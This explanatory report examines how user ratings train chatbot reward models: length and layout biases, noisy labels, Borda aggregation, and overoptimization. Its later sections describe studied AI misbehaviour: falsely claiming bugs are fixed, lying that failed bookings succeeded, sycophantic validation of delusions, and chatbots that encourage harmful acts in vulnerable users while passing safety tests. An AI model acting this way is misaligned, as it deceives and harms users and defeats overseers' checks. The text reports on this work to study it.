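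It is important to control for which model wrote an answer, because models have their own styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each model formats its answers distinctively, and that Claude wrote many answers with no bold text or headings. If people liked Claude's answers for some other reason, a comparison that ignored the model would make plain text look popular.

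These numbers are still associations, because nobody lengthened an answer and had it rated again. If a model adds a useful example, its answer will be both longer and better, and the improvement will appear in the equation as an effect of length. The twelve features can't rule this out, because none of them measures whether the answer was correct. The proxy for informativeness, for instance, counts numbers and capitalised words, and was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was.

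Length and layout also don't explain most of what people liked. The model and the screen position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The typical answer was only 57 words long because the dataset's creators capped the length. Doubling an answer's length may help a reader more at 50 words than at 500, so the figure of 5.56 could be quite different for the long answers that current chatbots write.

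Later in each conversation, participants chose between two answers from the same model. Their choices were harder to predict because such answers tend to be similar. Using the feature weights from the first turn, the researchers predicted the preferred answer correctly in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings, but by 1.84 points instead of 5.56. This comparison is probably closer to the situation of a company that generates several answers from one model and trains it towards the best.

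### What people say they want

Participants rated helpfulness and factuality as the most important qualities, at about 89 out of 100 each. The survey did not cover length or layout. On average, Chen and colleagues found almost no link between how much people cared about a quality and how much weight they gave the text feature meant to represent it, though they had expected a positive one.

Much of the problem seems to lie in the features rather than in people not knowing what they want, because counting words and phrases is a poor way to measure qualities like creativity. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each model, a link appeared between what people cared about and how they rated the models. People who cared more about creativity, for example, gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative.

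Specific requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in other conversations. A one-standard-deviation increase in such requests was associated with a 0.78-point drop in the weight on length, which is modest next to the average of 5.56.

Information about individual participants helped very little in predicting their choices. A single model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of first-turn answers. Adding the best personal information, including people's earlier comments, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste. Many chatbot users give far fewer ratings than these participants, so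 correcting for each user's preferences would be even harder.

### Changing only the layout or the wording

A researcher could test whether headings themselves raise ratings by showing half the readers an answer with headings and the other half the same sentences in plain paragraphs, then comparing the ratings. The compar:IA replays come close to this design for timing, because they keep the words fixed and change the delivery. PRISM and most other collections of human preferences do not include such a test for layout.

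In the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of comparisons by annotators, the number of headings differed by 263% between preferred and rejected answers. The difference was 76.5% for bold text and only 6.9% for list items. If annotators simply liked visual structure, lists should have shown a large difference too. Headings may be more attractive than lists, or the answers with headings may have been longer and more thorough, but we can't tell which from the counts.

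Wording can also mislead people about content. A 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. An annotator with time to check the facts might avoid this mistake, but a user who asked because she didn't know the answer has little besides the tone to judge it by.

If readers in an experiment of this kind preferred the version with headings, their overall ratings would not show whether they believed it was more accurate or just found it pleasant to read. To separate these explanations for streaming, Chen and colleagues propose in *Worth the Wait?* asking readers how likely a specific, checkable claim in the answer is to be true before asking what they think of the answer as a whole. The same question would work for headings, length or a confident tone.

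### When length and layout are part of quality

Users sometimes have good reason to prefer longer or more structured answers. If a user asks how to reset her router, a numbered list is better than a paragraph with the same words, because she can look away to press a button and then find her place again. But if she asks for a line to write in a condolence card, headings and bullet points make the answer worse. If she asks whether 1900 was a leap year, one sentence is enough, and four paragraphs on the history of the calendar mostly waste her time.

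The PRISM comments suggest that many people wanted fuller answers than they got. Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%. Their method missed about four-fifths of both kinds of request, so the true shares are probably higher. With answers of around 57 words, people surely preferred longer ones partly because they answered the question properly. The weight on length also rose with the length of the prompt, which makes sense if people who explain a problem in detail want a detailed reply.

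A developer who removed the whole effect of length from the ratings would also remove some credit for real quality. The part worth removing is the extra credit a long answer gets when a shorter one would have told the user just as much. Statistical corrections for style can adjust for length, but they can't identify that extra credit without a separate measure of whether the answer helped.

Speed raises a similar problem, and how to handle it depends on what the company uses the ratings for. If it wants to know how people like its product, the ratings should reflect slow answers, because waiting makes the experience worse. If it is training a model on the text, a good explanation shouldn't be marked down because the server was busy. But part of the wait does depend on the model, because shorter answers finish sooner and less reasoning lets them start sooner. A company that wants a quick model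 could measure the time directly and decide how much quality to give up for speed, instead of leaving that trade-off to users' reactions at the moment they gave a rating.

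## What does a single reward number learn from mixed ratings?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the effects of accidental ratings, users who don't rate, slow servers and differences in taste are all combined in that score. Random accidents mostly make the score less precise, and more ratings can fix that. The other three can give the wrong answer the highest score no matter how many ratings a company collects.

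### Random mistakes

Suppose a share $p$ of users like an answer, and a share $e$ of users tap the wrong button. Thumbs-up then come from users who like the answer and tap correctly, plus users who dislike it and slip:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

Suppose 80% of users like one answer and 60% like another. If 10% of taps are wrong, the answers get 74% and 58% thumbs-up. If 30% are wrong, they get 62% and 54%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 8, but the better answer stays ahead as long as the error rate $e$ is below one half. At one half, every answer gets 50%. With 30% of taps wrong, a developer needs about seven and a half times as many ratings to detect the difference between these two answers with the same confidence as with no wrong taps.

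Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels are mostly consistent with this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomising a quarter of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better answer. With entirely random labels, accuracy fell to 0.532, close to guessing.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels on up to half the pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of annotators' comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers for a small model, while a larger model reached that point at about 33%. Accuracy barely changed, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were swapped. This fits the formula, since random errors shrink the differences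 between scores before they change their order. A company that checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about quality, but the scores still rose with the length of the answer. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally common for every answer. Suppose users rate simple answers without error but misrate technical ones 30% of the time. A technical answer that 80% would approve on a careful reading then gets 62% thumbs-up and ranks below a simple answer that 70% approve. In Wu's experiments, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in score nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% furthest apart left it largely intact. People also seem most likely to make mistakes when two answers are close.

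The size of $e$ in practice is hard to estimate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an error-detection program flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspect. That figure is a poor estimate of the error rate, because the program can also flag labels from someone who read both answers carefully and has unusual taste. If all the flagged labels were random mistakes, the data would be close to useless.

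### Silence counted as dislike

If a developer gives every answer without a heart a 0, the reward model learns to predict how often an answer gets a heart:

$$P(\text{heart}) = q \cdot t$$

Here $q$ is the share of users who like the answer, and $t$ is the chance that a user who likes it reacts. Suppose one answer correctly explains a tax rule, and another is a cheerful farewell:

| | Users who like it ($q$) | Chance that they react ($t$) | Hearts per 10,000 users |
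|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Cheerful farewell | 60% | 0.4% | 24 |

The farewell wins easily, although fewer people like it. It would win whenever the people who like it were more than 1.5 times as likely to react as those who like the alternative, because 90% is 1.5 times 60%. More data would only strengthen the evidence for this ranking.

Medical records have the same problem. They list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for such data and explain that counting unlabelled cases as negative preserves the ranking if $t$ is the same for every case. The ranking also survives under a milder condition, that $t$ rises with $q$, so that people react more readily to the kinds of answers that more people like. Hearts would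 then be a reasonable guide to quality. The farewell breaks both conditions, because fewer people like it but those who do are more likely to react.

Oversampling the hearts, as Han and colleagues did, neither causes this problem nor fixes it. Raising hearts from 0.1% of the examples to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by 111 for every answer. The predicted chance of a heart rises from 0.09% to about 9% for the correct answer and from 0.24% to about 21% for the farewell. A reward model's raw score is the logarithm of the odds, so both scores rise by 4.7 and the farewell still scores about 1 point higher. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) shows that, in general, the shift is exactly equal for every answer only if the model can fit the true odds. Otherwise, the sampling can also change which mistakes the model makes.

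A developer who has thumbs-down ratings can leave out silent users and compare the percentage of ratings that are positive. Suppose that, for both answers, users who dislike an answer are three times as likely to react as users who like it. Per 10,000 users, the correct answer then gets 9 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, or 75% positive, and the farewell gets 24 thumbs-up and 48 thumbs-down, or 33% positive. Neither percentage matches the share of users who liked the answer, but the correct answer still ranks higher because the same ratio applies to both. If unhappy users are much more likely to complain about tax advice than about farewells, the order can be wrong again.

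### Causes that the text does not show

Suppose users' rating scores follow a simple rule:

$$\text{score} = a \cdot \text{quality} - b \cdot \text{delay}$$

Let $a$ be 1, and let $b$ be 0.1 points per second. The servers generate 20 words a second, so every 100 words take 5 seconds and lower the rating by half a point. A reward model given only the text can still predict the ratings very well by subtracting half a point for every 100 words.

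Now the company buys servers that are four times as fast:

| | Quality | Words | Wait before | Score before | Wait after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer | 8 | 400 | 20 s | 6.0 | 5 s | 7.5 |
| Brief answer | 7 | 100 | 5 s | 6.5 | 1.25 s | 6.9 |

Users now prefer the thorough answer, but the reward model still scores it 6.0 and the brief one 6.5. If the company keeps training its chatbot with this model, the chatbot will continue to cut useful material to avoid a wait that has mostly disappeared.

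In real data the penalty would probably be harder to spot, because people also tend to rate longer answers higher. If the extra text raised ratings by 0.8 points per 100 words and the wait lowered them by 0.5, the reward model would learn a bonus of 0.3 per 100 words. A developer inspecting the model would see a mild preference for length and have no reason to suspect that slow servers had affected it.

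A hidden cause can also make a worthless feature look valuable. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which users' engagement increases both the quality of an answer and its length. Users care only about quality, yet the regression gives length a weight of about 0.53. Length would get no weight if the reward model measured quality perfectly, but a model with only a rough estimate can use length as a second clue, because long answers in the data tend to be good. Length stops being a reliable clue once a chatbot trains on this reward, because padding an answer raises its score by about 0.53 points per unit of length without making it more useful to the reader.

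Recording the delay would help with the first example, but companies can't record everything that affects a rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their experiments used explicit information about what each user wanted, which a real company doesn't have. They doubt that better model designs can fully make up for this missing information, and recommend deliberately varying the suspected causes when collecting data.

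### Users who want different things

A rating also depends on who gives it, which the text doesn't show. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company's chatbot helps American students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students, or leave it out.

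Suppose 80% of the users are high-income, and they rate single answers:

| | High-income users who approve | Low-income users who approve | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 70% | 100% | 76% |
| Leaves it out | 90% | 25% | 77% |

A reward model trained on these ratings learns the average approval in the last column, so it scores answers that leave the grant out slightly higher. A thumbs-down from someone who skimmed an irrelevant paragraph counts as much as one from someone who nearly missed the money for her degree. A student who has never heard of the grant may not know to complain when the answer omits it.

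Numerical ratings could carry more information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on people's utilities (numbers for how much each answer is worth to them) recovers the average utility. The average would favour mentioning the grant if it helps a few people enormously and takes a few seconds of everyone else's time. In practice, users would have to report how strongly they feel on a common scale, and one person may give a 7 where another who feels just as strongly gives a 9.

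Comparisons between two answers don't solve this either. Here 80% of users might choose the version without the grant, and the reward model would learn to leave it out. With more than two answers, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of an answer $y$ is the average share of people who prefer it to another answer:

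$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)$$

In this formula, $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give every answer its own score. Under those conditions, $y$ gets a higher score than $y'$ exactly when $y$ has a higher Borda count.

The proof is short. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero and obtain, for each answer,

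$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the answer's average win rate, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. The right side increases with $r(y)$, so ranking answers by $r(y)$ must give the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to start running, and it can answer with a long plan, a medium one or a single line of encouragement. Of the people who compare these answers, 60% like the long plan best and the single line least. The other 40% like the medium plan best and the long plan least.

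| | Against long | Against medium | Against one line | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long plan | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Medium plan | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| One line | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.2 |

A majority prefers the long plan to each alternative, but the medium plan gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the single line. The fitted scores imply that only 42% of people prefer the long plan to the medium one, when 60% actually do. If the developer removes the single line from the data, the long plan moves into first place, so including a poor answer that almost nobody wants can change which of two good answers the chatbot learns to write.

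A language model produces the answers that people compare, and it often writes the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-copies can change the scores of the other answers, so the reward depends partly on what the model happened to write most often.

The Borda count also has advantages. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may suit a product with millions of users, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that it gives the same order as average utility when people's disagreements are like random noise, equally strong for every answer. They warn that giving full weight to the strongest feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences decide what everyone gets.

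Comparisons don't, in general, reveal how strong a preference is. If users split evenly between two answers, perhaps nobody cares or perhaps two camps care intensely, and one comparison per user gives the same data either way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a user whose utilities for two answers differ by $d$ picks the better one with probability $\sigma(kd)$, so a larger $k$ means more reliable choices. In the worst case, with one comparison per user, any method falls short of the best achievable average by a factor of about $k/2$. For large $k$, standard reward-model training can fall short by a factor of at least about $k$, and by far more when the trained model must also stay close to the original. More reliable choices make the worst case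 worse because someone who reliably picks an answer she likes only slightly more gives no hint that the difference is slight. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

Another weakness of real reward models is that they compute scores from shared features, so adjusting one answer's score moves others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model that adds up weighted features can score one answer above another that everyone prefers.

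Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context in real language-model training data. Annotators judged half of HH-RLHF by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the reward model gets no information about which criterion they used. On prompts designed to break a chatbot's safety rules, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored a harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The mixed model was much better than the harmlessness model at judging ordinary help, so training on both sets of labels produced a compromise between safety and helpfulness that nobody had chosen.

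### What happens when a chatbot chases the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Han and colleagues used it with $n = 4$ to pick training examples. Even if the score's errors are completely random, this method picks out answers that got lucky. Suppose quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. The best-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5, but its average quality is only 1.25, and the rest is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both averages set to zero,

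$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

Under this rule, a higher score still means higher quality, so optimizing for it gives disappointing results but does not lower quality. Quality falls only if the rating errors favour a particular kind of bad answer.

Suppose a programming chatbot's ordinary answers have an average quality of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But in 1% of answers, the chatbot says the bug is fixed when it isn't. Users often tap thumbs-up before running the code, so the reward model gives these answers a 4, although their true quality is −2.

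| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is a false fix | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.45 | −0.35 |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer helps when there are only a few to choose from, because false fixes are rare and the reward model is right about everything else. With 100 answers, there is usually a false fix among them, and it almost always scores highest. The average score of the selected answers rises with each increase in the number of answers, so a developer watching only the score would think the chatbot was still improving.

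This is overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising after the real quality has started to fall. It is a form of reward hacking, but the chatbot doesn't have to intend to cheat. With enough attempts, it will find responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Reinforcement learning does something similar more gradually. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the original model, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A modest error in the reward can therefore change behaviour a lot. Suppose the chatbot originally gives the farewell from earlier, which scored about 1 point higher than the correct answer, 5% of the time and the correct answer otherwise. The share of farewells rises to 27% with $\beta$ at 0.5 and to 73% with $\beta$ at 0.25.

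Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for any trait an answer can have. For a given prompt, the ideal solution makes the trait more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, taken over the original model's answers, is higher for answers with the trait than for those without it. Because the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight, a trait can spread even if answers that have it score worse on average, as long as a few of them score extremely well. The increase is also larger when the original model's answers are split between having the trait and lacking it, and small, at least at first, when the model almost never produces the trait.

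Researchers have measured overoptimization mostly in artificial settings, because asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimized against them. The true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ it followed the curve

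$$R = d(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, where all the improvement is gone. The researchers fitted it on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

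Larger reward models and more data both delayed the decline. Penalizing drift worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this result depends on their settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model along the way should help, though less each time.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but the pattern has held up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It is less clear whether overoptimization is worse in stronger chatbots. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of chatbot and found almost the same amount in both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites that result alongside two others. In one, more capable agents often got higher rewards but did worse at the real task. In the other, a model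 with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion.

Newer work has made the role of data more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a judge of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selections from up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

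$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence from the original model. If $K$ is the smaller of the two, the developer could safely optimize harder. If $\log M$ is smaller, optimizing harder gains nothing and risks making the chatbot worse. Logarithms grow very slowly, so a developer who has 1,000 comparisons and wants to raise the ceiling by about 40% needs a million.

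The measured improvements fitted the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve closely, and only slightly less well when the researchers randomly flipped 33.6% of the labels. But when Wu swapped half the labels, picking the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, even though the reward model's own scores still rose with every increase in $n$, the number of answers.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the model that defines true quality also supplies the labels, apart from any errors the researchers add at random. Every pair gets a label from the same judge, with one set of tastes, and slow servers don't affect the labels. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out another source of overoptimization, the gap between labels and what people really want. With user ratings, that gap may be the larger problem. A reward model with unlimited data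 and no random error would predict hearts perfectly but still score the cheerful farewell above the correct answer.

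## Do users reward agreement, and do models learn to exploit it?

If people rate agreement above honest disagreement, training on their ratings would encourage a chatbot to take users' side whatever they have done. This could damage users' relationships or health, a more serious problem than the nuisance of a chatbot that says goodbye too soon.

### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

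Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with users. They gave 11 language models about 11,600 questions and statements about things people had done or were thinking of doing. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

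The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove. The table shows how much people's answers on seven-point scales changed when the replies were approving rather than disapproving.

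| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again about similar problems | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants thought the approving replies were better, although those replies left them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

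The disapproving replies in the live chats were harsh, though. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not how they would rate a kind reply that also mentioned the other person's point of view. The researchers did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

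The difference in quality ratings was also modest. In the live chats it was about 9%, which implies that even the condemning chatbot averaged around 5 out of 7. These experiments didn't collect thumbs ratings, so we don't know how large the effect on those would be. A small advantage can still matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues warn that a reward model can learn from people's preferences that "agreement is good", and that a chatbot trained on its scores may then agree with false claims more often.

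### Thumbs-up for conversations that may harm the user

The best evidence on real thumbs ratings comes from Claude. *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The paper calls this disempowerment potential. Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

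In some of the flagged conversations, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In others, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, rated conversations where the potential was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it can't be fully explained by people rating some subjects, such as relationships, more generously than others, such as code.

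The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up was above average. The share was far below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its moral judgements, in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values. Users in these conversations often expressed regret, for example by saying "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent that Claude had drafted. Ratings apparently fall when people notice that something went wrong, and people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory usually haven't noticed.

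This comparison can't show that validation caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. Users may also differ in how readily they rate. Someone who feels that Claude is the only one who believes her may be especially keen to give a thumbs-up, which would raise the share of thumbs-up even if other users were just as satisfied. The language model that flagged the conversations also made mistakes.

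The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would encourage the same behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting from more answers neither substantially raised nor lowered the share that supported disempowerment, whereas selecting by raw thumbs ratings might have raised it.

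### Agreement in older preference data

The idea that human feedback rewards agreement goes back to annotators' comparisons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) fitted a statistical model to predict which of two answers people had preferred in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using 23 features such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The model predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

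However, agreeing with the user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, checked whether the user's claim was valid before measuring how far each answer agreed with it. The study used votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website for comparing models), the HH-RLHF dataset, and Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

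| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often appears where agreement is appropriate. That weakens the claim that people generally prefer flattery, but it is less reassuring about user feedback, because the preference was stronger in some cases in Chatbot Arena, the only one of the three datasets where people chose to visit a site and voted on answers to their own questions. Its voters preferred agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and the preference was about twice as strong for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. The figure for invalid moral claims may come from fairly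 few pairs, though, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100.

Models can also learn to agree before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models at each stage of training, using three sycophancy tests. In all nine comparisons, models trained only to predict text and imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

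These models learned from public datasets of paired answers, so the result is only weak evidence of what thumbs ratings from a live product would add. But it does mean a developer can't assume that a chatbot's sycophancy came from user feedback.

### A simulation of training on thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains on thumbs from users who reward the wrong things. Trying this on real people would have been expensive and probably unethical, so they simulated the users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. It took part in four kinds of conversation:

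| Setting | What the user wants | What tends to earn high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support with an urge, such as gambling, smoking or violence | Encouraging the urge |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure |
| Advice | An opinion on trying something risky for the first time | Persuading the user, who then enjoys it |
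| Politics | The chatbot's view on a political question | Agreeing with the user |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 openings for these conversations. A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In the advice setting, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead because Llama was not realistic enough. They scored each reply by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For longer conversations, they averaged these scores over the turns.

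The researchers turned these scores into thumbs ratings by giving a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth, and discarding the rest. They used this method because language models were very bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally, as real users do.

The chatbot was then trained with KTO on the labelled conversations, which makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. The updated chatbot held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. If a slightly more encouraging answer was rated well in one round, the chatbot could therefore build on it with a bolder one in the next.

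Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and more of the simulated users went on to take the harmful action. Its political answers often agreed with the user even before training, and became more extreme afterwards.

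### Targeting a small minority

Not everyone wants a therapist to encourage their worst urges, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these vulnerable users rewarded encouragement. The rest were described as independent and gave more sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

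A small group can have this effect because the chatbot can treat users differently. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that cautions everyone gets an average rating of 7.94, one that encourages everyone gets 2.14, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users gets 8.02. A developer who saw the average rise from 7.94 to 8.02 could easily mistake the change for a minor improvement.

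With these numbers, encouraging a user raises the chatbot's expected reward whenever the available clues put the user's chance of being vulnerable above 60%. Any trait that correlates with vulnerability can serve as a clue. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the researchers removed the descriptions of gullibility and instead made the vulnerable users like red and the others like blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones.

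When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot could identify vulnerable users only from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Annotators are usually harder to target this way, because the model has no information about which of them will judge its answer.

### What the tests and filters missed

The researchers gave the trained chatbots standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the therapy chatbot's scores were indistinguishable from those of the original model. The test questions contained nothing to suggest a vulnerable user, so the chatbot answered them normally.

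Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers asked it to reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. It did this even though its training never involved written reasoning.

Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when examples from HH-RLHF made up as much as 75% of the training data. A second safety dataset worked no better. In the therapy setting, the extra training made the harmful behaviour harder to detect, because it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests without making its advice to vulnerable users safer.

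Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

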